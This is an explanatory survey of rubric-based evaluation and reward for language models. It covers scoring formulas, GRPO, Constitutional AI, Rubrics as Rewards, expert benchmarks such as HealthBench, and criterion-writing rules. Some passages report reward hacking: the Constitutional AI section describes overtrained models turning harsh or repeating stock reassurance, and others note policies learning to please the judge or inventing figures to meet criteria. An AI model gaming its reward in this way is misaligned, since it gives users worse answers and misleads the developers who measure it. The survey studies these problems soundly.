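# Rubrics for evaluating and training AI models: writing criteria, revising them and checking their coverage

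## What a rubric is and how it produces a score

A rubric is a set of written criteria, usually weighted, for scoring answers to a task. Teachers have marked essays and exams with rubrics for decades. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now use rubrics to score the text their models write, both to compare models and to train them.

Each *criterion* states one requirement, and its *weight* is the number of points that requirement is worth. The *judge*, which many papers call a "verifier", decides whether an answer meets the criterion. The judge is usually another language model that reads the question, the answer and the criterion, but occasionally it is a person.

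Many tasks need no rubric. A script can compare the answer to an arithmetic problem with the known result, or run code against tests. But if a parent asks what to do about a two-year-old with a fever of 39 °C, two good replies might not share a sentence. An exact-match check would fail at least one of them, and nobody could list every acceptable reply in advance.

Instead of using a rubric, a developer can ask a judge for one overall grade, say from 1 to 10. This is easy and works on any text, but *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) collects several reasons to distrust the result. When a judge weighs many qualities at once, its impression of one affects its impression of another, so a fluent answer seems more accurate than it is. Grades also tend to bunch on a single value, such as 3 out of 5. And a developer who sees a 6 cannot tell whether the answer left out the dose of medicine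 or just rambled.

### Holistic, analytic and atomic rubrics

Rubrics come from educational measurement, where they turned a marker's unstated sense of quality into standards that another marker could reproduce. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han et al., 2026) borrows from that field a distinction between three kinds of rubric, based on how finely they divide the judgment. A *holistic* rubric yields one judgment of the whole answer, like the grade from 1 to 10 above. An *analytic* rubric splits quality into dimensions and grades each on a scale, so the fever advice might earn 4 out of 5 for safety and 2 for completeness. An *atomic* rubric reduces every criterion to a yes/no question, such as whether the answer warns against aspirin.

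Researchers define rubrics and their types differently. Chen and colleagues treat holistic rubrics as a forerunner rather than as rubrics in the full sense, while Rao and Callison-Burch call any rubric with separately scored criteria "analytic", even if the criteria are yes/no. Criteria can also apply to the steps of a model's reasoning instead of its final answer, which helps catch right answers based on bad logic.

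Most current work uses yes/no criteria, and some evidence suggests that judges apply them more accurately. Rao and Callison-Burch had Google's Gemini-3-Flash grade 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. It matched the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, a yes/no criterion, but only 38% to 58% on four qualities with graded scales, where its errors were usually off by one step. The test had only one yes/no criterion, so the higher agreement could be due to factual accuracy itself as much as to the yes/no format.

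Model judges can disagree with human markers even on yes/no criteria. The same toolkit graded students' answers to four college chemistry questions against 27 yes/no criteria that human markers had already applied. On 819 held-out decisions, Gemini-3-Flash, a general-purpose model, agreed with the human markers 78.0% of the time, and 80.7% after seeing five graded examples. A much smaller model that other researchers had trained for this task reached 86.8%. These disagreements carry over into any score that adds up the verdicts.

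### The scoring formula

A *rubric score* is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets. In symbols, let $w_i$ be the weight of criterion $i$, and let $v_i$ be 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Then

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}.$$

The score is the sum of the weights of all the criteria the answer meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights, which is the most an answer could earn.

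An invented rubric for the parent's question, the *fever rubric*, makes this concrete:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| A. Lists warning signs that need urgent care | 5 |
| B. Says to dose medicine by body weight | 5 |
| C. Advises fluids | 3 |
| D. Warns against aspirin | 3 |
| E. Uses plain language | 1 |

The positive weights sum to 17. An answer that lists the warning signs, advises fluids and uses plain language meets A, C and E, so it scores (5 + 3 + 1)/17 = 9/17, or about 0.53.

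All five are *presence-based* criteria, which reward an answer for containing something. A rubric can also have *absence-based* criteria, which check for errors or unwanted content and often have negative weights. Suppose a sixth criterion, "recommends a cold bath", had weight −3. If the answer above made that mistake, its score would drop to 6/17, because the penalty reduces the numerator but not the denominator. An answer that made the same mistake and met only the plain-language criterion would score −2/17. Rao and Callison-Burch clip negative scores to 0 so that scores stay between 0 and 1. When every criterion in a rubric is a penalty, they start from 1 and subtract the penalties.

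Some projects let the judge give partial credit. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write research reports using search tools, the judge may return 0, 0.5 or 1 for each criterion. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for the same kind of task, uses whole numbers from 0 to 4 and rescales them. If the fever answer named only one warning sign and earned half credit for A, its score would fall from 9/17 to 6.5/17. That seems fairer than all or nothing, but the judge then has to decide how fully an answer meets each criterion, which yes/no criteria avoid.

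A sum also loses information. An answer that meets B, D and E scores 9/17 as well, but it tells the parent how much medicine to give and never mentions when to go to hospital. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, and add that fixed points do not reflect how well a criterion separates the answers being scored. They borrow a model from the statistics of testing that gives each criterion a difficulty and a power to discriminate, then estimates an answer's quality from the whole pattern of verdicts. The model assumes that all the criteria indicate one shared quality. That is debatable for the fever rubric, because knowing the warning signs and knowing the dose are separate and the parent needs both.

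A stricter rule gives credit only if an answer meets every criterion, so the answer that scored 9/17 fails. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) ranks leading models this way on 75 prompts. The best model passes 40.4% of them, five models pass fewer than 5%, and two of those five pass none. These scores probably make the answers look worse than they are, because small failure rates compound. A model that meets each of 20 criteria 95% of the time, independently, meets all 20 only 36% of the time.

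### Ranking models with rubric scores

A benchmark ranks models by giving each the same prompts, scoring the answers and averaging the scores. The best-known one that uses rubrics is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians.

The choice of judge affects the score a good deal. Rao and Callison-Burch rescored three commercial research systems on 65 questions with a total of 931 criteria, once with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge and once with Gemini-3-Flash. OpenAI's system scored 0.62 under the first judge and 0.77 under the second. Both judges ranked Google's system first, OpenAI's second and xAI's third, but the gap between the top two was statistically significant under only one judge. The benchmark's creators, using an older judge, had found OpenAI's system narrowly ahead of Google's. A rubric score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing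 which judge produced it, and small gaps between ranked systems may not be reliable.

### Rewarding answers in training

The other use is reinforcement learning. The model in training, called the *policy*, writes answers, and each answer receives a number called a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make highly rewarded answers more likely. With a rubric, the reward is the rubric score. The judge that applies the rubric is another AI system, so no person has to read the answers.

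Most of the work described here uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train a second large model to predict how much reward to expect, so that the algorithm can tell a good result from an ordinary one. GRPO drops that model. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other. The *advantage* of answer $i$ is

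$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while further terms stop the policy from moving too far at once. Because everything depends on the comparison within the group, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, developers often sample many more answers per prompt than with other methods. *DeepSeekMath* used 64.

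Take four answers to the parent's question:

| Criteria met | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, E | 14/17 | +1.41 |
| A, C, E | 9/17 | 0 |
| B, D, E | 9/17 | 0 |
| C, E | 4/17 | −1.41 |

Training pushes the policy toward the first answer and away from the last, and the two in the middle don't move it either way. One of those two is the only answer with the aspirin warning, so training on this group doesn't favour the warning, even though D is worth 3 points. Criterion E also has no effect, because all four answers meet it and subtracting the mean removes the point it adds to each score. (A criterion that nearly every answer meets is *saturated*.) Dividing by 17 makes no difference either, because it shrinks the scores, their mean and their spread by the same factor. The calculation also leaves out anything the criteria don't mention.

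### Constitutional AI: general principles

Training on written standards predates rubric rewards by some years. The precursor that later work cites most often is *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a chatbot to be less harmful without any human labels of harm. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a "constitution". In a supervised phase, a model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised its own answer against a randomly drawn principle and rewrote it. The researchers then trained a model on the rewritten answers. In the reinforcement learning phase, that model produced pairs of answers, and another model picked the better of each pair according to a random principle. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give.

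These 182,831 choices and 135,296 human judgments of helpfulness were used to train a *preference model*. The model assigns a single number to any answer, and that number was used as the reward.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting models as significantly more harmless than models trained on human labels, and not much less helpful. The comparison was somewhat biased toward the new method, because the researchers had told the crowdworkers to prefer answers that explain an objection over evasive ones, whereas the older human labels had rewarded evasion. With too much training, the models became harsh, or responded to most provocative prompts by telling people that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". This is an early example of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a higher reward while moving away from the quality the reward was meant to measure.

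Principles like these are more general than a rubric. The same 16 apply to a question about hacking a neighbour's wifi and to one about race, and none covers a detail such as whether an answer gives a dose by body weight. The preference model also does not record which principle an answer violated. Bai and colleagues found that the number of principles had no significant effect on the harmlessness scores of the rewritten answers, although they expected a larger set to make the answers more varied.

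### Rubrics as Rewards: criteria for each prompt

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI (2025) moved from general principles to criteria written for each prompt. They assembled about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions, each with a reference answer, and used OpenAI models to turn each reference answer into a rubric, with 7.5 criteria on average. One question asks how much bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. An answer earns points for using the right formula, stating the safe dose of about 150 mEq over four hours, and explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first.

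They compared two ways of turning verdicts into a reward. In *explicit aggregation*, the judge rules on each criterion separately, and a formula adds the weights of the criteria met and divides by the sum of all the weights. Essential criteria weigh 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. This gives the same result as the formula above as long as no weight is negative, so the researchers word pitfalls as virtues ("avoids misinformation"). In *implicit aggregation*, the judge sees the whole rubric, including the importance labels, and gives one overall grade from 1 to 10. An implicit judge could decide that leaving out the dose is worse than leaving out the warning signs, while the explicit formula would score the two omissions equally. In a related design, from *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), the judge writes its own criteria and weights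 before grading.

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It wrote 16 answers per prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored them, and GRPO used the scores to update the policy. Implicit aggregation brought relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of hard science questions, over a policy trained on plain 1-to-10 grades. It also did best overall among the rubric methods. Using the same generic criteria for every prompt did worse than using prompt-specific ones.

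A smaller experiment, with 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 held out, helps to separate the causes:

| What the policy learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers, by imitation | 20.4% |
| Overall grade | 23.9% |
| Overall grade, judge sees reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on reference answer | 35.9% |

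Adding either a reference answer or a rubric to the plain grade gains about 8 points, and adding both gains 12. So the rubric helps, but a reference answer would also have supplied much of the same information. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method significantly beats grading against a reference, but the margin in this table is 0.3 points, with no error bars.

The weights mattered less than one might expect. In a further comparison, training on the essential criteria alone gave 34.9%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubric, so breadth seems to help. Removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%, while removing the pitfalls made no difference. The paper attributes the lack of effect from removing pitfalls to models being bad at guessing which mistakes a policy will make. Careless wording may also contribute. The pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric reads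 "Does not mention the risks" of overcorrection, which describes a fault, so a positive weight would reward the omission.

The HealthBench gains may also overstate how much the policy improved at medicine, because GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and the final evaluation. The policy may have partly learned to produce answers that this judge scores highly. The multiple-choice gain is much less open to this doubt, but it is also smaller. A separate test suggested that rubrics improve the judging itself. It measured how often judges preferred an answer approved by medical practitioners to a deliberately damaged version of it. Judges of every size did so more often with a rubric, and the smallest judges improved the most.

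A model trained with rubric rewards can improve on open-ended questions but get worse at other tasks. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared Rubicon-Preview, an open model that another team trained with rubric rewards, with the model it started from. Rubicon-Preview did better on several benchmarks of open-ended writing but was worse at following precise instructions.

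### Rubric rewards in laboratories' reports

Large developers adopted the method quickly. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the model compares pairs of its own answers against a mixture of rubrics: core ones that express the company's values, "prescriptive" ones meant to prevent reward hacking, and others that staff wrote for particular kinds of instruction. Moonshot also used rubrics to select examples of tool use that met the criteria for success. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes extending rubric rewards from chat to agents that write code, search the web or produce documents, using several alternative rubrics so that the model does not overfit to one. The judges are generative reward models, which are language models that assess an answer in words rather than only giving a number, and they give graded scores rather than yes/no verdicts. DeepSeek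 trained its V3.2 model on general tasks with this type of judge and a separate rubric for each prompt. The data-labelling vendor Kili Technology reports that DeepSeek used rubric-guided data to build a similar judge for hard-to-verify tasks in its later V4 model, but Kili sells such data and so has an interest in the claim.

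## How experts write criteria

For most of the best-known rubric benchmarks, professionals write the criteria by hand. Developers recruit doctors, lawyers or bankers, ask them for realistic tasks, and have them list what a good answer must contain and how much each item is worth. A second expert usually checks the list. The work is slow, and even the finished rubrics have gaps and errors.

### HealthBench

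OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 with 48,562 criteria, which 262 physicians wrote for its 5,000 conversations. A criterion's point value can be negative (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) later used these rubrics to grade the AI summaries that Google shows with its search results. Across the 3,474 questions it covered, about 70% of the criteria described content to include and 30% described content to avoid. The median question had 12 criteria, with a range of 2 to 48.

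About 85% of those criteria applied to a single conversation. The rest came from a set of 34 "consensus" criteria that recur across conversations. A criterion written for the parent of the feverish two-year-old might require a dose based on body weight. A consensus criterion might be that the answer sends the person to emergency care if the symptoms call for it, which would also apply to a question about chest pain.

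Researchers can measure how consistently people apply a shared criterion, because it is used on many answers. But the judge has to work out what it means in each new case, which may make verdicts less consistent. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) ranked family doctors and two AI systems on simulated consultations. Two patient actors each completed ten of the scenarios, so the rankings from their consultations could be compared. With criteria written for the case, the two rankings agreed moderately to strongly (a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.92, depending on the category). Agreement varied more with shared criteria, though ten scenarios is a small sample.

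HealthBench's judge is GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. To test it, physicians graded 29,511 model answers against the shared criteria and gave 60,896 verdicts, about two per answer. The measure of agreement is *macro-F1*, which stops a judge from looking good by always giving the more common verdict. For the verdict "met", let $a$ be the number of times the judge and the physician both give it, and $b$ the number of times only one of them does. Then

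$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{2a+b},$$

and macro-F1 is the average of this figure and the same figure for "not met". Suppose physicians mark 90 of 100 criteria as met and the judge answers "met" every time. The two agree 90% of the time, but F1 is 0.95 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so macro-F1 is only 0.47.

GPT-4.1 reached 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* reports 0.707 from a rerun on 3,000 of the answers. So the judge is informative but makes many mistakes. The test covers only the 34 shared criteria, so anyone who relies on HealthBench scores has to assume that the judge does about as well on the criteria written for single conversations, which are the large majority.

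HealthBench also includes example answers written by experts. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) considered using these as reference answers in *Rubricon*, a method for generating rubrics with language models, but decided against it after finding that the answers do not score highly under HealthBench's own rubrics. This fits a result from *Rubrics as Rewards*, where the policy trained to imitate expert answers had the lowest HealthBench score of the methods compared.

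Perhaps the rubrics require more than a good doctor would write. Physicians writing a rubric try to think of everything, whereas they would tell a patient only the few things that matter most. In one HealthBench conversation, a user writes that a friend has severe throat swelling after eating peanuts. Gemini 2.5 Flash replied that this was an emergency and said to call an ambulance immediately, use an EpiPen if the friend had one and monitor his breathing. This reply scored 0.208, while a fuller one from Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.338.

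But the experts' answers may be incomplete, or the people who wrote them may have disagreed with those who wrote the criteria. The judge may also misread terse answers. A panel that compared the experts' answers with high-scoring model answers, without seeing the rubrics, could help separate these explanations. If the rubrics do ask for too much, a policy trained on them will learn to write longer answers than patients need.

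### Choosing tasks and recruiting experts

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) recruited 182 law and finance professionals, who had to pass a résumé check and a qualification test. The lawyers needed a law degree, and the finance experts needed a master's degree, the CFA qualification or six years of experience. The professionals wrote 1,100 questions of the kind they or their clients would ask. For about 30% of these, the expert first exchanged several messages with a chatbot to build context.

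For *ProfBench*, a benchmark from the chipmaker NVIDIA, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) asked 38 experts in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting for tasks they might give a junior colleague, such as writing a report of several pages. Each expert could contribute at most five of the 80 tasks, so that no one person's tastes would dominate.

The wording of a prompt limits how good its rubric can be. Akyürek and colleagues encouraged lawyers to hint at the relevant jurisdiction, because otherwise two sound answers could rest on different laws. Prompts in ProfBench average about 2,000 characters and spell out their sub-questions, which makes it less likely that an answer loses points for taking a different approach. Such detailed prompts are less realistic, at least outside professional work, since few parents asking about a child's fever, for example, would write that much.

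Developers also favour tasks that current models fail. *Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a ByteDance benchmark of 1,346 professional tasks, kept prompts that were hard for leading models. *Beyond Fluency* (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues, 2026), a small benchmark of Saudi dialect, revised or dropped any prompt that a test model answered perfectly. Hard tasks help distinguish models, but they make absolute scores difficult to interpret. The best model's 66% on XpertBench probably understates how well it would do on ordinary professional tasks.

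### Drafting with or without a language model

Wang and colleagues barred their experts from using language models at any stage. For each task, the expert wrote around 15 to 60 criteria and justified each one. ByteDance instead had Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro draft a rubric from the prompt and an expert's reference answer. The expert who had written the prompt, or another expert, then revised the draft.

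Criteria drafted by a model might favour answers that resemble the model's own. Wang and colleagues point to DeepResearch Bench, for which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the criteria and the reference answers. No expert had verified the criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored more than 48.5 out of 50 on all four of the benchmark's dimensions. *Xpertbench* shows no sign of such favouritism. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted some of its rubrics and was the main judge, but came last of 14 models.

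Starting from a model's draft might also narrow the expert's attention, because it is easier to correct what is on the page than to notice what is missing. Testing this would require comparing two rubrics for the same tasks, one built from a model's draft and one written from scratch, and Liu and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

### Rules for wording a criterion

The projects agree on most of the rules for a good criterion. The table applies five of them to the fever rubric, drawing on the standards in *PRBench* and a style guide by Tkachenko and colleagues. They wrote the guide for models, but it suits people just as well.

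| Rule | Bad version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| One requirement each | "Advises fluids and warns against aspirin" | Two criteria: "Advises giving the child fluids" and "Warns against giving the child aspirin" |
| Self-contained | "Gives the right dose for the child" | "States that a dose of paracetamol is 10 to 15 mg per kilogram of body weight" |
| Explicit pass condition | "Lists warning signs that need urgent care" | "Names at least two of these as reasons to seek urgent care: trouble breathing, a stiff neck, a seizure, unusual drowsiness" |
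| No overlap | "Advises fluids" and "Explains how to prevent dehydration" | Only "Advises giving the child fluids" |
| No invented precision | "Says to see a doctor after exactly 72 hours of fever" | "Says to see a doctor if the fever persists, with a limit of between two and five days" |

If a criterion bundles two requirements, an answer that meets only one gets no credit. Tkachenko and colleagues allow bundling as an exception when neither half is useful alone, as with latitude and longitude. The dose of a medicine and the time between doses might qualify, since a parent who knows only the dose could repeat it too soon.

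How self-contained a criterion must be depends on what the judge sees. HealthBench's judge reads the whole conversation, including the fact that the child is two. The judges in *ProfBench* and *Rubricon* see only the answer and one criterion, so they would have to guess the child's age and rely on their own training for the right dose.

Criterion A of the fever rubric originally lacked a clear pass condition. One judge might pass an answer that names a single warning sign, while another might expect four. Criterion E, "Uses plain language", has the same problem. The revised version of A requires two signs. This threshold is arbitrary, since there is no medical reason to choose two, but every judge will apply the same one.

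Overlap between criteria changes the weights unintentionally. In the original fever rubric, an answer that leaves out fluids loses 3 of 17 points, or 18%. If the rubric also has a criterion about dehydration worth 3 points, the same answer loses 6 of 20 points, or 30%.

A criterion is too precise when it requires a figure that the prompt does not supply and that a good answer would not necessarily include. Tkachenko and colleagues warn that such a criterion rewards a model for making up the figure and penalizes one for stating that it lacks the figure. A numerical criterion can also give more digits than its tolerance justifies. One chemistry criterion in ProfBench requires a volume of 0.11938 litres but accepts anything within 0.001 litres, so the last two digits make almost no difference.

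Published rubrics do not always follow the rules against bundling requirements and overlapping criteria. A sample rubric in *PRBench*, on how a bank can survive a liquidity shock, gives 10 points for stating "all 4" of a list of steps. One of the steps is a collateral upgrade (swapping weaker assets for safer ones), and another criterion gives 7 points for explaining it. An answer that gets the other three steps right but never mentions collateral therefore earns none of the 17 points.

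### Mutually exclusive, collectively exhaustive

Akyürek and colleagues ask for criteria that are "mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive", meaning that no two criteria reward or penalise the same thing and that together they cover every aspect of a perfect answer.

Overlapping criteria are much easier to find than missing ones, because everything the reviewer needs is on the page. A rubric with 17 criteria has 136 pairs, and a patient reviewer could check them all. But there is no list of everything that matters in an answer, so a reviewer can't compare the rubric against one to find what's missing. A missing criterion doesn't show up in the scores either. An answer with instructions to repeat the medicine every hour could still get 17/17 on the fever rubric, because no criterion mentions the time between doses.

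Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues make the goal more manageable by having native speakers write the correct answer first, then requiring the criteria to cover all of it, which a reviewer can check. But if the written answer omits something, the criteria will too. Many tasks also have several good answers, so criteria drawn from one may penalise the others.

Errors are especially hard to anticipate because there are so many ways to be wrong. Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues therefore finalise the positive criteria before they see any model's answer, then add penalties for mistakes that each model actually made. They recorded 466 errors, including failures on positive criteria, in 124 answers. Adding penalties afterwards catches mistakes that would be hard to predict, such as reading an idiom of thanks as a remark about skin colour. But the penalties then differ between models, so the comparison is fair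 only if the graders look equally hard for errors in every answer.

### What a weight expresses

After writing the criteria, the experts assign each one a weight. In *PRBench*, they first choose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number within that level, so that weights run from −10 to +10. *ProfBench* uses four levels of 1 to 4 points. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of investment banking work built with 502 bankers, uses levels of 1, 3, 5 and 10.

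With these numbers, an answer can make up for one critical omission by meeting four of the least important criteria in ProfBench, or ten in BankerToolBench. Neither paper bases its ratio on evidence about what users would accept.

Experts often use "critical" to mean that an answer without this element is unacceptable, whatever else it does well. A weighted sum can't express that, because an answer that meets everything on the fever rubric except the warning signs still scores 12/17. Lau and colleagues partly solve the problem by also reporting how often a model meets every critical criterion. Bankers reviewed each of these criteria to make sure that work failing it would be unfit to send to a client, though passing them all doesn't guarantee that the work is good enough to send. The best model, GPT-5.4, met slightly more than half of the criteria overall but passed every critical one on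 only 2% of tasks.

In practice, the weights vary less than the scales allow. About half of ProfBench's criteria are "major" and only 3% fall in the lowest category, presumably because experts rarely write criteria for things that hardly matter. Experts also sometimes give a less important criterion more weight than a more important one, which some coverage checks can detect.

Negative weights raise a problem of their own. Penalising a cold bath by 3 points and rewarding its absence by 3 points express the same judgment, but the usual formula treats them differently, because its denominator includes only positive weights. When Akyürek and colleagues compare categories of criteria, they correct for this by measuring from the lowest possible score:

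$$\tilde{s} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i - m}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i - m},$$

where $m$ is the sum of the negative weights. If the fever rubric includes the cold-bath penalty, then $m = -3$. An answer that earns 9 points and avoids the mistake scores 12/20 = 0.60 instead of 9/17 = 0.53, exactly as if avoiding a cold bath were a virtue worth 3 points.

### Second review

In *ProfBench*, an expert revises the prompt, then the rubric, then the grading of three sample answers, moving on from each only when a reviewer approves it. For one physics task, the reviewer objected that several criteria used variables that only earlier criteria had defined, and the expert rewrote those criteria. Reviewers marked 41.4% of criteria as needing improvement at some stage. *ProfBench* omits the full list of requirements because the company that supplied the experts considers it confidential.

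At ByteDance, at least one more expert reads every rubric line by line, and senior experts spot-check about 30% of the tasks. For *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), a benchmark of medical consultations, three experts vote on each criterion. The team keeps a criterion if at least two of them want to keep it, then merges criteria that overlap.

For PRBench, a second expert edits each rubric and software checks it against the wording rules. An independent expert then marks every criterion as justified or not. These experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. This supports the criteria that were written, but it isn't evidence that the rubrics are complete, because the experts judged only the criteria already in them.

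Reviewers also miss mistakes. Tkachenko and colleagues excluded ProfBench's chemistry tasks from their experiments because they found vague or hedged criteria and inconsistent demands for precision. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a criterion requires the answer to identify the formation of an ylide, a reactive intermediate, as a substitution reaction. The judge marked the criterion as unmet, reasoning that substitution makes a salt, which a base then turns into the ylide by removing a proton. Wang and colleagues count this as the judge's mistake, but the judge's explanation is the standard textbook account, so it seems more likely that the expert worded the criterion loosely.

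### What experts disagree about

Experts who accept a criterion can still disagree about whether an answer meets it. Researchers often measure this with a statistic called kappa, which discounts the agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. If two experts each mark 70% of criteria as met, they will agree 58% of the time even if they judge at random. Actual agreement of 83% then gives a kappa of about 0.6.

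On 101 PRBench tasks, pairs of experts agreed with a kappa of 0.589 and a macro-F1 of 0.813. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other (0.605 and 0.802). In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, two groups of physicians judged the same 82,500 pairs of answers and criteria. Macro-F1 between the groups averaged 0.772 and ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on which model had written the answers. When experts disagree this much, even a perfect judge would contradict some of them, which limits how accurate any judge can appear.

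ProfBench's experts agreed far more, with a kappa of 0.912 on 1,127 verdicts. Many of its criteria name a specific number or fact, which probably leaves less to interpret. But when people without expertise regraded 367 of the criteria for Tkachenko and colleagues, they matched the experts only 64% of the time, with a kappa of 0.281. GPT-5 mini matched the experts on 72.5% of the same criteria, with a kappa of 0.455. The criteria may therefore be clear only to experts, which would break the *Rubricon* style guide's rule that grading should not require specialised knowledge.

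Experts repeatedly have trouble deciding whether an answer must state a point outright. In a ProfBench chemistry task, one criterion asked for the definition of a quantity. The answer used the right formula in a calculation but didn't present it as a definition. The expert marked the criterion as not met, while the model judge marked it as met. Either reading is defensible. The experts in *Beyond Fluency* therefore record for each criterion whether an answer must make the point explicitly or may imply it.

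### The cost of expert rubrics

| Benchmark | Field | Experts | Tasks | Criteria | Average per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Medicine | 262 | 5,000 | 48,562 | about 12 |
| PRBench | Law, finance | 182 | 1,100 | 19,356 | 18 |
| ProfBench | Science, business | 38 | 80 | about 2,450 | 31 |
| XpertBench | Seven fields | over 1,000 | 1,346 | about 23,000 | 17 |
| BankerToolBench | Investment banking | 502 | 100 | about 15,000 | 150 |

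(HealthBench's average comes from the 3,474 questions mentioned above.)

Developers seldom publish what they paid experts, but Wang and colleagues report that each ProfBench task took an expert 10 to 20 hours, including writing the prompt and rubric and grading three answers. For 80 tasks, that is 800 to 1,600 hours, or roughly 20 to 40 minutes per criterion, not counting the reviewers' time. The experts' hourly pay often exceeded what they would earn in a full-time job. In *BankerToolBench*, just completing a task took a banker 5 hours on average and up to 21.

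Running a finished benchmark costs little compared with writing its criteria. Wang and colleagues put the cost of testing OpenAI's o3 model at $48 on ProfBench, with 16 answers per task, and at up to $300 on HealthBench. Experts must write new criteria for every task, and training needs thousands of prompts. At ProfBench's pace, experts would need 100,000 to 200,000 hours to write rubrics for 10,000 of them.

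## How language models draft criteria

Because experts are too slow to write rubrics for all the prompts used in training, developers often have language models write them. The simplest way is to show a model the prompt and ask for a list. Most other methods give the model more to work from:

| Method | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the instruction | The prompt | A checklist for that prompt |
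| Contrasting answers | The prompt, a better answer and a worse one | Criteria that explain the difference |
| Pooling drafts | The prompt, a reference answer and several models' drafts | One merged rubric, with harder criteria added |
| Retrieval | The prompt, and rubrics or documents on similar questions | A more specific rubric for that prompt |
| Building a tree | The prompt, and test answers for checking | Broad requirements split into criteria |
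| Training a generator | Many prompts, often with people's choices between answers | A model that writes rubrics for new prompts |

### Splitting the instruction into a checklist

TICK, which Cook and colleagues introduced in 2024, prompts a model to turn an instruction into yes/no questions. This works well if the requirements are explicit in the instruction. For example, "Write three sentences in Spanish about rain" becomes three questions, one each about the number of sentences, the language and the topic.

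The parent's question about the feverish two-year-old states almost no requirements. Splitting it literally into criteria gives "Does the answer say what to do about the fever?" and "Is the advice suitable for a two-year-old?" A capable model would probably add a criterion about warning signs from general knowledge, but nothing in the prompt suggests one.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares this direct method with one that starts from failures. Four small models of different sizes first answer the instruction. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, then reads their answers and lists the ways an answer could fail, with a weight from 0 to 100 for each. If one of the small models recommended aspirin for the child, the checklist would probably include a question about aspirin.

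The researchers rated both kinds of checklist for 50 instructions and preferred the failure-based one 56% of the time and the direct one 38%. They also rated the failure-based checklists as more comprehensive (82 against 74). GPT-4o's ratings of checklists for 500 instructions also favored the failure-based ones overall, but scored them lower on comprehensiveness (65 against 69). So the failed answers may help more with writing checkable criteria than with finding missing criteria.

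Failure-based checklists also worked better in training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met every constraint in 71.4% of cases on FollowBench, a test of instruction following. Training raised this to 72.8% with direct checklists and 75.3% with failure-based ones. On IFEval, which mostly tests formatting, training with direct checklists slightly lowered the average score.

In early experiments, the trained models sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly, leave out unnecessary material and use a suitable tone. Splitting the instruction into criteria would not have produced this requirement, because people don't think to say that they want their question answered.

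### Contrasting better and worse answers

*OpenRubrics* (2025) shows a model a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt and asks for criteria that explain the preference. It then discards rubrics that don't reproduce the preference. *QUBRIC* (2026), a related method, prompts the model to write criteria for what only the better answer does, for content that both answers share (since it is probably essential), and for the correct behaviour wherever the worse answer goes wrong.

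Suppose the better answer tells the parent to dose paracetamol by body weight, offer fluids and go to hospital if the child has trouble breathing. The worse one suggests a spoonful of paracetamol, fluids and a cold bath.

| Comparison | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Only the better answer gives a warning sign | Names warning signs that need urgent care |
| Only the better answer doses by weight | Says to dose medicine by body weight |
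| Both advise fluids | Advises fluids |
| The worse answer suggests a cold bath | Advises against cold baths |

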